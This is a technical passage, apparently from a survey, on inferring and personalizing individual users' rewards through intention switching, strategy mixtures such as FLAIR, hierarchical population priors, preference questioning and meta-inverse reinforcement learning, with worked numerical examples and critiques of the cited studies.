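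The switching probabilities can depend on measured features of the situation, such as whether a barrier is ahead. In one simulated grid, a traveller who met a barrier gave up and headed home with probability 0.269. The researchers removed every demonstration that passed through one of the barrier cells, and the model still predicted the switching there accurately.

Another test used GPS records from 59 Singapore taxis with the same origin and destination. One learned reward heavily penalized distance from the destination, and the other favoured detours along two particular roads. Drivers on the direct route rarely switched, while drivers on a detour tended to continue it at low speed and abandon it at high speed. EM grouping found two versions of the direct reward and missed the detours. The switching model also gave the trips a higher likelihood, but this is weak evidence because the score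 included the trips used for training. As with extra groups, allowing switches can't worsen the best fit to the training data.

Switching can also make a model too flexible, because if the reward can change at every step, some sequence of rewards will fit almost any behaviour. In Nguyen and colleagues' opening example, a driver on the way to lunch leaves the highway because a toll has come into effect, but a single reward with a weight on money would predict the same thing. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore looks for the explanation with the fewest switches, and gives an algorithm that finds it in polynomial time.

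A switch may also depend on what happened long before. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) simulates a traveller whose chance of giving up rises by 15 percentage points with each barrier. The current state doesn't show how many barriers the traveller has met. An earlier method added recent history to the state, but in a maze with 127 positions, remembering two of them takes 16,129 states. The paper instead uses a small recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the past and outputs a probability for each intention at every step.

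On records of ten thirsty mice in such a maze, their model found intentions they named water, home and explore. Its log-likelihood on held-out data was −0.65, against −0.73 for the earlier method. If these are averages per step, as their size suggests, the model typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of 52%, up from 48% with the earlier method. However, the network's input at each step includes the action the mouse took. If the test used the same inputs, the network could select the intention that best fitted an action it had already been given, so part of the improvement may not come from prediction.

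### When users share a task but differ in style

Tennis players all want to win the point, but some rush the net and others wait for a mistake. Putting them in separate groups means learning what counts as winning from scratch for each group. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, instead split the reward for strategy i into two parts:

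R_i(s,a) = R_0(s,a) + α_i S_i(s,a)

Here R_0 is a task reward common to everyone, S_i is a reward for the strategy alone, and α_i is a weight the researchers set in advance. Both rewards are neural networks.

The method builds on adversarial IRL (AIRL), which resembles GAIL but gives the discriminator a particular form:

D = exp(R_i(s,a)) / (exp(R_i(s,a)) + π_i(a|s))

When the policy π_i matches the demonstrations and D is 1/2, R_i must equal log π_i, so the learned reward still shows which actions the demonstrators favoured, unlike the flat reward in EM-GAIL.

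Demonstrations alone can't determine the split, because we could move any amount from R_0 into every α_i S_i without changing the totals. Training therefore penalizes the average size of S_i, multiplied by α_i, which moves whatever the strategies have in common into R_0. If we do this for the hurried and careful users and penalize the squared differences, the shared part is the average of their weights, (0.5, 0.5), which suits neither. The shared part is a meaningful "task" only if users have a common aim that they put first, as Chen and colleagues assume they do.

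One simulation used 20 ways of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The learned task reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true one, compared with 0.51 for a single AIRL reward. For a simulated hopping robot, the figures were 0.943 and 0.89. The strategy rewards were also closer to the truth than rewards fitted to each strategy separately, though less decisively, with an average correlation of 0.78 instead of 0.64 over the 20 strategies (p = 0.043, one-sided).

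The researchers then recruited ten graduate students to teach a robot arm table tennis by moving it through the strokes. Each student recorded push, slice and topspin strokes, forehand and backhand. After 30 minutes of training per strategy, the robot hit 83% of the balls, and with topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90% successfully. The researchers didn't run a competing method on the robot. They also assigned the strokes and gave the method the labels, so the trial shows that a robot can learn several styles but doesn't test whether it can infer which one a person prefers.

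### Describing a new user as a mixture

A new player's stroke might fall somewhere between topspin and slice. FLAIR, short for "fast lifelong adaptive inverse reinforcement learning", handles such users by combining strategies that it already has. Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, designed it for demonstrations that arrive one at a time without labels. For each new demonstration, the decision rule is:

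1. Find the mixture of existing strategies whose behaviour is closest to the demonstration. Call the remaining distance D_mix.
2. If D_mix is below a threshold ε, accept the mixture.
3. Otherwise, train a new strategy on this demonstration with AIRL, and call its distance D_new.
4. If D_mix is less than D_new, keep the mixture anyway. If not, add the new strategy to the collection.

The distance estimates the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the states in the demonstration and the states the robot visits. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. To find a good mixture, FLAIR tries up to 2,000 random sets of weights in simulation. The researchers tuned ε by hand for each task, choosing 1 for balancing the pole, 8 for a walking robot and 40 for landing a spacecraft.

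A mixture averages the strategies' actions at each moment:

a = Σ_j w_j a_j

where the weights w_j are non-negative and sum to one. This can go badly wrong. If one strategy steers left around a parked car and another steers right, their average drives into it. FLAIR should reject such a mixture, because it runs each one and compares the result with the demonstration.

Some methods for personalizing language models mix rewards, which also differs from mixing actions. Suppose a passenger has weights of (0.5, 0.5), halfway between hurried and careful users, and C is at (6, 6). Mixing the two groups' rewards equally gives the passenger's true weights, and the best route is C, worth 6. Routes can't be averaged, so the nearest equivalent to mixing actions is to choose at random between the groups' favourites, A and B, which are worth only 5 each to this passenger.

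FLAIR learns a task reward and strategy rewards as well as policies, and it ties the strategy rewards to the mixture weights. If a stroke is half topspin, its total topspin reward should be log 2, or 0.69, below that of a pure topspin stroke. This follows from the modelling choice to treat a mixture weight as a ratio of two probabilities. Tying the rewards to the weights improved the average task score for balancing the pole from −129.6 to −38.5 (closer to zero is better).

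With ten simulated demonstrations per task, FLAIR scored higher on the task than either AIRL fitted to each demonstration or the earlier distillation method. Mixing policies also let it reach a given quality of fit with 77–79% fewer practice runs than the other two methods needed to train policies. But for the walking robot, AIRL gave the demonstrated actions a higher likelihood than FLAIR did. The distillation method scored lower than AIRL on two of the three tasks even though it had the true strategy labels, so sharing a reward can also cause negative transfer.

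In a larger test with 100 demonstrations per task, FLAIR created only 17, 10 and 6 strategies for the three tasks. The researchers made 95 of each 100 demonstrations by mixing five base policies, so the data suited the method unusually well. Even so, FLAIR created more strategies than there were base policies in every task.

### Would people recognize their own style?

Chen and colleagues also tested mixtures on a real robot arm playing table tennis. One student taught it the push, slice, topspin and lob. Another 28 students each demonstrated their preferred stroke five times and later returned to rate the robot. They watched, in random order, four strokes from each of three policies: the mixture closest to their own demonstrations, the mixture furthest from them, and a policy trained from scratch on their demonstrations alone. The policy trained from scratch imitated actions directly because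 AIRL produced nothing usable in the 20 practice runs allowed.

| Policy | Task score (16–80) | Style score (24–120) |
|---|---|---|
| Closest mixture | 66.9 | 96.6 |
| Furthest mixture | 59.5 | 70.3 |
| Trained from scratch | 56.6 | 90.0 |

The closest mixture beat the furthest one by 26 points on style, so participants noticed when the robot's style was wrong. The closest mixture also beat training from scratch by a large margin on playing well, but by only 6.6 points on style. The reported p-value for that 6.6-point difference, 0.032, matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Several participants called the policies trained from scratch "jerky" or "noisy", which may have lowered those policies' style scores too.

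The trial didn't test the decision rule, because the robot chose among 20 mixtures prepared in advance and never added a strategy. Participants also didn't rate the closest of the four original strokes on its own, so the trial doesn't show whether a mixture serves people better than putting each of them in the nearest group.

### What each method costs

| Method | What a new user adds | Data in the main test | What we could tell the user |
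|---|---|---|---|
| EM-GAIL | Nothing, if the intentions are known | 1,500–2,500 steps per intention for the simulated robots | Which intention each step probably served |
| Switching rewards | Nothing, if the rewards are known | 59 taxi trips | What each reward favours and when drivers switch |
| Task and strategy rewards | A new network for each new strategy | Three recordings of each stroke per person | Which situations each reward scores highly |
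| FLAIR | One weight per existing strategy | Five recordings of one stroke per person | The share of each strategy |

The switching model needs few parameters when features predict the switches. For the taxis, it had 14 reward weights and 4 switching weights, whereas separate switching probabilities for all 193 road segments would have required 386 numbers. But all the drivers shared the same weights and each taxi had only one trip, so the model can learn when drivers tend to abandon a detour, but not whether one driver gives up sooner than the others. The mouse model's recurrent network has about 50,000 parameters with four intentions, so it needs much longer records, and it's harder to see why it predicts a switch.

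In the table-tennis trials, each new strategy reward had over a thousand network weights, while a FLAIR mixture of four strokes had only three free numbers, since the four mixture weights sum to one. Fitting so few numbers works only if FLAIR already has a good collection of strategies. If early users all play alike, it has little to mix for later ones. FLAIR's rewards also keep changing as it trains, and in the test with 100 demonstrations, its task reward became slightly less accurate as more demonstrations arrived.

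A mixture is easy to describe. One of the robot's strokes was 90% topspin and 10% lob, which a player could understand and correct. But these percentages describe how someone plays, not why, so they are little help in predicting how that person would play against a different opponent or with a heavier racket. The taxi rewards come closer to an explanation, because a driver could say whether they prefer Depot Road or were only avoiding traffic. None of these studies asked users to check the inferred objectives, and the table-tennis players rated only the robot's strokes.

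## How does a prior from other users help with a new one?

FLAIR can describe a new player with three numbers because it considers only mixtures of the strokes it already has. A population prior learned from earlier users is less restrictive. It assigns higher probability to some reward weights than others without ruling any out. The new user's demonstrations then update the prior.

### Three levels

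The model behind a population prior is hierarchical. At the top are population parameters λ, such as the average weight on speed and how widely people vary around it. Each user's weights w_u are a draw from the distribution that λ describes. At the bottom, each user's demonstrations D_u depend on w_u as in ordinary IRL. For N users, the joint distribution is

p(λ) Π_u p(w_u | λ) P(D_u | w_u)

where p(λ) is our belief about the population before we have seen anyone.

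If we already knew λ, Alice's trips would tell us nothing about Bob. Since we don't, her trips change our belief about λ, and λ affects what we expect of Bob. Fitting the model to N earlier users therefore gives a prediction for a newcomer:

p(w_new | D_1, ..., D_N) = ∫ p(w_new | λ) p(λ | D_1, ..., D_N) dλ

When a new user gives a demonstration, we multiply the population prior by P(D_new | w_new) and rescale the result so that it sums to one.

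Some methods use a shortcut called empirical Bayes, which finds the single best λ and treats it as known. A fully hierarchical method keeps the uncertainty about λ, which matters when there are few earlier users.

### Bayesian multitask IRL

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) applied this structure to IRL. In its model, each demonstration comes from a "task" with its own reward. The tasks can belong to different people, or to one person with different aims. The paper develops two versions of the model, which link rewards to behaviour in different ways.

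One version assumes that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ). Each task has its own β, drawn from a population distribution. The rewards, one for each state, are positive and sum to one. They come from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters the model learns from all the tasks together. Making the rewards sum to one fixes their scale, so a large β can no longer substitute for a large reward. But the rewards are tied to particular states, so what the model learns about the population carries over to a new environment less easily than weights on features would.

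Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf call the exponential rule "rather awkward and hard to justify". Their other version starts with a prior on how close to optimal people are. It infers the person's policy from the demonstration and computes how much that policy would lose under each candidate reward. The prior gives the probability that this loss is below any threshold ε. For a given threshold, all rewards that keep the loss below it are equally likely, unless we have other reasons to favour some of them.

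Suppose we know that someone always takes route A in the three-route example with C at (4, 4), and that the candidates for the speed weight are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Always taking A loses nothing if the weight is 0.9 or 0.5, and loses 8 if it is 0.1. With an exponential prior whose average loss is 2, the probabilities of these weights are 49.7%, 49.7% and 0.6%. Under the exponential choice rule with β = 1, by contrast, ten trips along A make a weight of 0.9 about 5,000 times as likely as 0.5, because someone who values A and B equally should take B just as often. The optimality prior allows for a person who doesn't mind which route they take and sticks to A out of habit.

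The simplest way to fit the model is to draw λ at random, then draw a reward and a β for every task, and weight the whole draw by the probability it gives to all the demonstrations. This is impractical with many tasks, because a draw gets substantial weight only if it explains the demonstrations from every task. If one random reward in ten explains a typical demonstration, only one draw in 10²⁰ explains twenty of them. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf therefore also use Metropolis-Hastings sampling, as Choi and Kim do. Evaluating each candidate reward still requires solving a planning problem, which is one reason to train a network that approximates the prior and the update together, as meta-learning does.

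They prove a guarantee for the optimality version when there is a finite list of candidate rewards, each between 0 and 1. With K sampled policies, the average error in the estimated values is at most

(2 + ½ √(ln K)) / ((1 − γ) √K)

For γ = 0.95 and K = 10,000, this is 0.70, while the values themselves can be as large as 20. The theorem concerns computational error, which shrinks to zero with more samples, but drawing them doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having few demonstrations.

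Their main test used random simulated environments with 20 tasks and one 50-step demonstration per task. The baseline was the model from their earlier paper, *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011), which fitted one reward to all the demonstrations. Even this pooled fit produced better policies than the demonstrators' own, because a planner doesn't repeat a demonstrator's random errors. The hierarchical model did better still, and its loss fell as the number of tasks grew, while the pooled fit's loss slowly rose. In a smaller test, they divided ten demonstrations among one, two, five or ten tasks, and the hierarchical model's advantage over simple imitation grew with the number of tasks.

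These results support the idea, but the conditions were favourable because the simulated rewards came from the kind of Dirichlet distribution the model assumes and the demonstrators followed its choice rule. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf compared the model with three older IRL methods but don't say whether they fitted these to each task separately, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the population prior and how much from allowing each task its own reward.

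### Shrinkage in numbers

A simpler model shows what the population prior does for a new user. Suppose each demonstration directly measures the user's weight on speed, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. Real demonstrations are less direct, but this keeps the arithmetic easy. Suppose also that weights across the population are normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2.

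To learn that spread of 0.2 from earlier users, we have to separate real differences from noise. If each user gave four demonstrations, their averages would have a variance of 0.08. Noise accounts for 0.4²/4 = 0.04 of this, which leaves 0.04 for real differences, or a standard deviation of 0.2. If we didn't subtract the noise, we would overestimate the spread as 0.28. With only eight earlier users, the mean would also be uncertain by about 0.1, so a fully hierarchical prior for the new user would have a spread of 0.22.

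Now suppose a newcomer's demonstrations average 0.9. If we know the population's mean and spread, the best estimate after n demonstrations is

0.5 + (n / (n + 4)) × (0.9 − 0.5)

The 4 is the noise variance divided by the population variance, 0.16/0.04, so the prior carries the same weight as four demonstrations. The estimate is 0.58 after one demonstration, 0.70 after four and 0.82 after sixteen. The prior pulls the estimate towards the population mean, an effect called shrinkage.

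The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error over the whole population for three ways of estimating a newcomer's weight:

| Demonstrations | Population mean alone | Newcomer's data alone | Both, with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Shrinkage helps most when the new user's data and the data from other users are about equally reliable, which happens somewhere between one and sixteen demonstrations. With one demonstration, it is only slightly better than using the other users' data alone, and with sixteen it is only slightly better than using the new user's data alone.

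Shrinkage gives better estimates on average, but worse ones for some users. If the newcomer's true weight is 0.9, the typical error after four demonstrations is 0.22 with shrinkage and 0.20 without, because the shrunken estimate is usually too low. At that point, this mild negative transfer affects anyone whose weight is more than about 0.35 from the mean, which is 8% of the population.

The population's spread determines how much information users share. If the spread were 0.05, the prior would count as much as 64 demonstrations, and the result would be close to a pooled fit. If it were 0.8, the prior would count as much as a quarter of a demonstration, and the result would be close to fitting each user separately. *IntelligentPooling* (2020), a method for mobile-health apps, models each user's weights as w_pop + u_i, a population part plus a personal deviation, and pools more when users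 appear more alike in the data. The designer can also choose which weights vary between people. The app observes rewards directly instead of inferring them from demonstrations, but the sharing works the same way.

With several features, a population prior can also help estimate preferences that the new user hasn't shown. Suppose that among earlier users the weights on speed and comfort have equal spreads and a correlation of −0.8. Then a demonstration that raises the estimate for speed by 0.2 lowers the estimate for comfort by 0.16, even if comfort played no part in it. This partly solves the earlier problem of a user whose recorded trips were all on empty roads. If people who drive fast on empty roads usually worry less about collisions, we can make a reasonable guess about how much this user worries about them. But the guess relies on other people's behaviour, and we can't make it if the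 earlier users only drove on empty roads too.

### When the prior has the wrong shape

The normal distribution suits a population in which most people are near the average. Suppose instead that half the users have a speed weight of 0.1 and half have 0.9. The mean is still 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so we could fit a normal prior with those values. For a newcomer whose demonstrations average 0.9, this prior would give an estimate of 0.70 after one demonstration and 0.82 after four.

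The estimate improves much faster with a prior that puts half its probability on each of the two true weights, because the normal prior puts most of its probability on weights that nobody has. One reading of 0.9 is about 7.4 times as likely from someone at 0.9 as from someone at 0.1, so the newcomer has an 88% chance of being at 0.9 and the estimate is 0.80. After four demonstrations, the estimate is 0.90.

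But the two-point prior is far worse for someone who belongs to neither group. If a newcomer's true weight is 0.6 and sixteen demonstrations average 0.6, the two-point prior gives an estimate of 0.90 with more than 99.9% probability, while the normal prior gives 0.59. More demonstrations only raise the probability of the wrong answer, because the two-point prior gives the true weight zero probability. A safer prior puts most of the probability near the known groups and spreads the rest widely, much as Choi and Kim's rule for new trajectories includes a term for a reward nobody has shown before.

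### A test with informed and uniform priors

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) tested different priors with 54 students. In the study's computer game, a soldier searches 40 sites that may hide gunmen, and an automated adviser recommends whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the robot takes about 15 seconds, while meeting a gunman without it reduces the soldier's health. The reward has two features, health and time, whose weights sum to one. An adviser that learns can update its distribution over the weight on health after each choice the student makes.

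Each student played one mission with each of three advisers. The fixed adviser assumed that the student shared its own weights. The predicting adviser learned the student's weights to forecast whether the student would follow its advice, but still planned with its own. The adaptive adviser planned with the student's learned weights. In one experiment, learning started from a prior based on earlier participants, and in the other it started from a uniform prior. The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 1:

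| Starting prior | Fixed | Predicting | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| From earlier participants (30 students) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Uniform (24 students) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

Adapting to the student raised trust only in the experiment with the uniform prior. Bhat and Shi conclude that personalizing helps only when a good prior is unavailable. However, the fixed adviser doesn't learn, so the starting prior can't explain why its score was 0.73 in one experiment and 0.42 in the other. Its own weights were probably much closer to the students' in the experiment where it scored 0.73. If so, the experiments show that adapting helps when the shared reward it replaces is poor, and adds little when that reward is good and users are alike. These users were alike, since all attended one university and most put health first.

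Adapting didn't significantly improve the team's results in either experiment. With the informed prior, students said they were less willing to rely on the adaptive adviser than on the fixed one (3.70 versus 4.34 on a seven-point scale). Bhat and Shi suggest that small changes in the adaptive adviser's behaviour may have made it seem less predictable.

To build the informed prior, they ran the learning algorithm on older data, starting from a uniform prior, and produced an "average" distribution. If that means averaging the participants' individual posteriors, the result is too wide, because each posterior includes uncertainty from limited data. A hierarchical fit avoids this problem. In our example of earlier users with four demonstrations each, averaging would give a spread of 0.35 instead of 0.2.

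### Planning brings back the average user

After a few demonstrations, the system has a posterior over the user's reward and has to act. The natural aim is to maximize expected reward. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues show what this involves. Let f_π(s,a) be how often policy π takes action a in state s, and let P(k | D) be the probability that reward r_k is the user's, given the demonstrations D. Then the expected reward of the policy is

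Σ_k P(k | D) Σ_(s,a) f_π(s,a) r_k(s,a) = Σ_(s,a) f_π(s,a) [Σ_k P(k | D) r_k(s,a)]

We can swap the sums because the policy's behavior doesn't depend on which reward is the true one. The expression in brackets is the posterior average reward, so the best policy is the one optimal for that average. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) had already proved this for any distribution over rewards, showing that the policy minimizes the expected loss from every starting state.

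So the system still plans for the average user. If a newcomer is equally likely to be hurried or careful, it plans for weights of (0.5, 0.5), even though neither type has those weights. It would choose the same plan for a newcomer who was certain to have them. Unlike a pooled fit, the hierarchical model keeps both possibilities in its posterior, so later evidence can show which type the newcomer is.

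Acting on the average reward is usually better than acting on the most probable one. Suppose C is at (6, 6) and the newcomer has a 55% chance of being hurried. The most probable reward favours A, which is worth 5.4 on average, while the average reward favours C, which is worth 6. Ramachandran and Amir also warn that when the posterior has several peaks, the highest one may not represent it well.

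Like a weighted sum over several users, the average depends on how we scale the rewards. With even odds, tripling the careful user's weights would make B worth 14 on average and A 6, so the system would choose B. Here the scale determines which guess about a single user counts for more, and again we can't infer the scale from behaviour.

### Playing safe

With even odds and C back at (4, 4), the system has these options:

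| Choice | If the user is hurried | If the user is careful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Learn the user's type, then choose | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Without more information, maximizing expected reward means taking A or B and risking a trip worth only 1. A system that maximizes the worst-case reward takes C, which is worth 4 to either kind of user. The average reward is then 1 lower, which is reasonable if a very bad trip would drive the user away.

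A worst-case rule gives up more expected reward as the system learns, because it ignores probabilities. If the user is 99% likely to be hurried, A is worth 8.92 on average, yet the rule still selects C. Noisy demonstrations never completely rule out careful weights, so this choice never changes. A coin toss between A and B also gives both kinds of user 5 in expectation, so C is the cautious choice only if we care about how each individual trip turns out.

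A related rule minimizes the largest regret, where regret is how much worse a choice is than the best one for that user. A's largest regret is 8, for a careful user, and C's is 5, so this rule also leads to C. The two rules differ when some possibility is bad whatever the system does. Suppose the user might hate travel so much that every route is worth −10. Then the worst case is −10 for all three routes, and the worst-case rule gives no reason to prefer one. Every route has zero regret for that user, so the largest regrets don't change and the regret rule still leads to C. Wang and Boutilier also use regret to choose questions, looking for those that reduce the largest regret as quickly as possible. This approach needs only a set of possible preferences, not a population prior, so it can be useful when there are no earlier users.

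*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets a target between the average and the worst case: a policy with at least a 1 − δ probability of coming within ε of the best possible reward. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, route A meets the target once the user is at least 95% likely to be hurried. If the user is equally likely to be hurried or not, no route meets it, so the system should gather more information.

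### When a question is worth asking

Planning for the average assumes that the system learns nothing more before it acts. If it can first ask a question that reveals the user's type, its expected reward at even odds rises from 5 to 9, so the question is worth up to 4. If the answer is right only 80% of the time, the question is worth 2.4.

The value of asking falls as evidence builds up. If the user is hurried with probability p above one half, a system that doesn't ask would take A, and knowing the user's type is worth 8(1 − p), or 0.8 at p = 0.9. If a question annoys the user by the equivalent of 1 unit, the system should ask only when p is below 0.875. If the answer will guide ten trips, it could be worth up to ten times as much, though the system might also learn the user's type by watching the first few.

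Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, proposed this way of choosing questions long before chatbots used it. Their system starts with a prior over a person's preferences, and that prior can come from similar people. It values each question by how much the answer would improve the decision, and stops asking when the expected loss from its recommendation falls below a threshold. Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* points out that a good decision rarely requires knowing all of someone's preferences, so a system can skip any question whose burden outweighs its benefit to the decision.

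The most informative question isn't always the most useful one. Suppose a newcomer's speed weight is 0.9 with probability 45%, 0.7 with probability 45% and 0.1 with probability 10%. Asking whether it is 0.9 gives 0.99 bits of information, but A is the best choice after either answer, so the question is worth nothing. Asking whether it is 0.1 gives 0.47 bits, but a yes would switch the choice from A to B, so the question is worth 0.8. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning* similarly notes that once a system knows one action is better than another in some state, learning more about the rewards there may improve the reward estimate without improving the policy.

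A system can also ask for a demonstration. People who demonstrate a task without guidance may neglect some features, so the method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) asks for further demonstrations aimed at the features the first ones left unclear. It assumes the person's reward stays the same but fits separate rationality parameters to the two sets of demonstrations. Otherwise, carelessness about a feature in the first set could look like indifference to it.

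A system can't always resolve its uncertainty about a user's reward before it starts acting. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that nobody wants a household robot that must learn how to paint the walls before it will bake a cake. They suggest balancing immediate reward against learning and keeping options open. To keep options open, they compute how much an action would reduce what the system could still achieve under each possible reward, then penalize the action by a multiple of the average reduction. If the user is equally likely to be hurried or careful, turning onto route A reduces what the car can achieve by 0 for a hurried user and 8 for a careful one, an average of 4. With a large enough penalty, the car could still drive to the junction but would wait there and ask before turning.

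### Five questions for a new chatbot user

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a prior learned from earlier users to choose which questions to ask a new one. Its system, CAPE, learns from earlier users' complete preference profiles, which record how much each person wants things like a conversational tone, worked examples or formal definitions. It summarizes a user with a hidden variable z that links these preferences. After each answer, it updates its belief about z by Bayes' rule, which also changes its predictions about preferences it hasn't asked about. It then asks either about the preference it is least sure of or about the one that would reveal most about z. Both criteria measure how informative an answer would be, so they don't directly measure how much it would improve the final response.

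In one example, CAPE first asks two users whether they want a conversational tone. When one says yes, CAPE next asks that user about humour, and when the other says no, it asks about formal definitions.

They tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense questions. For each problem, CAPE considered 15 preferences and could ask five questions. A typical user cared about two to four of those preferences. GPT-4.1, a language model, then wrote an answer and scored how well it matched the user's preferences. In the table, 0 is the score for an answer written with no knowledge of the user, and 100 is the score for one written with the full profile. The last column shows the scores for a language model that learned to ask questions by reinforcement learning.

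| Kind of question | Population average, no questions | CAPE, five questions | Reinforcement learning, five questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 73.2 | 77.4 | 71.4 |
| Mathematical | 74.3 | 80.1 | 76.2 |
| Social | 82.1 | 87.3 | 71.3 |
| Common-sense | 72.4 | 78.2 | 55.2 |

Most of the benefit came from knowing what people generally want. Asking five questions improved on the population average by only four to six points. The model trained by reinforcement learning also asked questions, but it scored below that average on three of the four tests. On the mathematical problems, its next question never depended on the user's last answer. Bose and colleagues also report earlier work in which 29% of leading models' attempts to ask about preferences led to answers that fit the user worse than a generic answer did.

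The links between preferences mattered more than the choice of questions. When Bose and colleagues removed the links, CAPE stayed close to the population average however many questions it asked. With the links, five well-chosen questions closed 24% of the gap between the population average and the full profile, while five random ones closed 21%, so choosing well saved about one question.

All the users were simulated, with fixed preferences that they reported when asked. Real people may be inconsistent or change their minds, and may not know how much they want worked examples until they see one. Bose and colleagues also warn that the links could carry social biases from earlier users to new ones, and recommend letting users correct what the system has inferred. This matters most for someone who differs from the people the system learned from, because after only five answers, most of that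 person's profile still comes from others.

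## Can a system be trained to adapt from a few demonstrations?

To use a population prior, someone has to choose the features and the shape of the distribution, and the system has to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward. Meta-learning replaces much of this work by training a network on many earlier tasks, so that a few demonstrations are enough for the next one. When the network represents a reward, this is called meta-IRL.

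### Learning where to start

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called MandRIL. Its reward is a neural network with parameters θ that works from images, so nobody has to choose features by hand. Each training task comes with several demonstrations, which the method splits into two sets. The inner step adapts the reward to the first set:

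φ = θ − α ∇L_train(θ)

Here α is the step size, and L_train is the maximum-entropy IRL loss, which is low when the reward makes the demonstrations probable. The outer step checks how well the adapted reward φ explains the second set, and changes θ to improve the result over all the training tasks:

minimize Σ_i L_test,i(θ − α ∇L_train,i(θ))

For a new task, the system starts from the trained θ and takes only inner steps. Xu and colleagues trained with a few inner steps, but found that results on new tasks kept improving for up to 20 steps.

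A simpler way to use the earlier tasks would be to find the θ with the lowest average loss, then fine-tune it on the new task. This starts from a pooled fit, which isn't necessarily a good place to start. Suppose hurried users have a speed weight of 0.9 and careful users 0.1. An error of e in the weight gives a loss of ½he², where h is larger when the demonstrations show the weight more clearly. Let h be 4 for hurried users and 1 for careful ones. With α = 0.2, one inner step removes 80% of the error for a hurried user but only 20% for a careful one. The table adds up the losses for one user of each kind:

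| Starting weight | Loss before adapting | Loss after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74, which minimizes average loss | 0.256 | 0.133 |
| 0.26, which minimizes loss after one step | 0.832 | 0.041 |

The better start for adapting is close to the careful users, because hurried users' demonstrations will correct it quickly. This start is more than three times worse than the average-loss start before the adaptation step, but more than three times better after it. If h were the same for both kinds of user, both methods would start at 0.5.

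MandRIL takes more computation to train because the outer step has to account for how φ changes with θ. In the example, raising θ by 0.1 raises φ by 0.02 for hurried users and by 0.08 for careful ones. In MandRIL, calculating this change involves second derivatives of the loss. For every task, the method solves for one policy under θ and another under φ, then calculates how the first would change with θ. The published formula simplifies this by counting only how a place's reward affects visits to that place, although making one road more attractive also reduces traffic on others. The method also needs a manageable number of states and known transition probabilities.

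### When a starting point acts as a prior

*Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) connects this kind of training to the population priors of the previous section. In linear regression with squared error, a few gradient steps from θ give exactly the most probable parameters under a Gaussian prior centred on θ. Stopping early keeps the estimate near θ, as a prior would. The spread of this implied prior depends on the step size, the number of steps and the curvature of the loss.

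We can see this in the earlier shrinkage example, where the population mean was 0.5 and a newcomer's demonstrations averaged 0.9. If we average the loss over the demonstrations, as MandRIL does, one step with α = 0.08 moves the estimate halfway, to 0.70. With four demonstrations, this is exactly the estimate that the population prior gives. But the step also gives 0.70 with one demonstration or with sixteen, when the estimates should be 0.58 and 0.82. It acts like a prior that has the same weight as the data, however much data there is. A second step would move the estimate to 0.80, so one remedy is to take more steps when there are more demonstrations.

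The equivalence is exact only if the loss is quadratic in the parameters, which isn't true of a deep reward network. Xu and colleagues call it a "coarse approximation" in that case, and Grant and colleagues note that the result need not be the most probable set of parameters. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the reward can be much more sensitive to some of a network's parameters than to others. So parameters close to θ don't guarantee a reward close to those of earlier users.

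The result is also a single reward with no measure of uncertainty. If a newcomer could be either hurried or careful, the system could not tell from φ that it should ask. Grant and colleagues suggest approximating the uncertainty from the curvature around the estimate, but this describes only one peak of the distribution and could miss the other type of user.

### Fetching cups and avoiding sprites

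Xu and colleagues tested MandRIL in simulated houses, where the reward network had to interpret first-person views. In navigation tasks, the agent had to reach an object or a room. In pick-and-place tasks, it had to collect an object and take it somewhere else. They trained on 1,004 tasks, then gave the system five demonstrations of each new one. Some new tasks were in houses from the training set, and others were in houses the system had never seen. The table shows how often the best policy for the learned reward succeeded:

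| Method | New tasks, familiar houses | New tasks, new houses |
|---|---|---|
| MandRIL | 77.3% | 82.6% |
| Training from scratch | 65.4% | 76.5% |
| Average-gradient pretraining, then fine-tuning | 60.8% | 73.3% |
| MandRIL before adapting | 20.7% | 25.3% |

Pretraining on the average gradient did worse than ignoring the earlier tasks, which is negative transfer. Perhaps fine-tuning first had to undo a reward for going to every place where an earlier task had ended. MandRIL's starting reward was nearly useless on its own, but a few steps of fine-tuning made it the best of the four. As in the example with h, a reward can be a good starting point for adapting even if acting on it directly would work badly.

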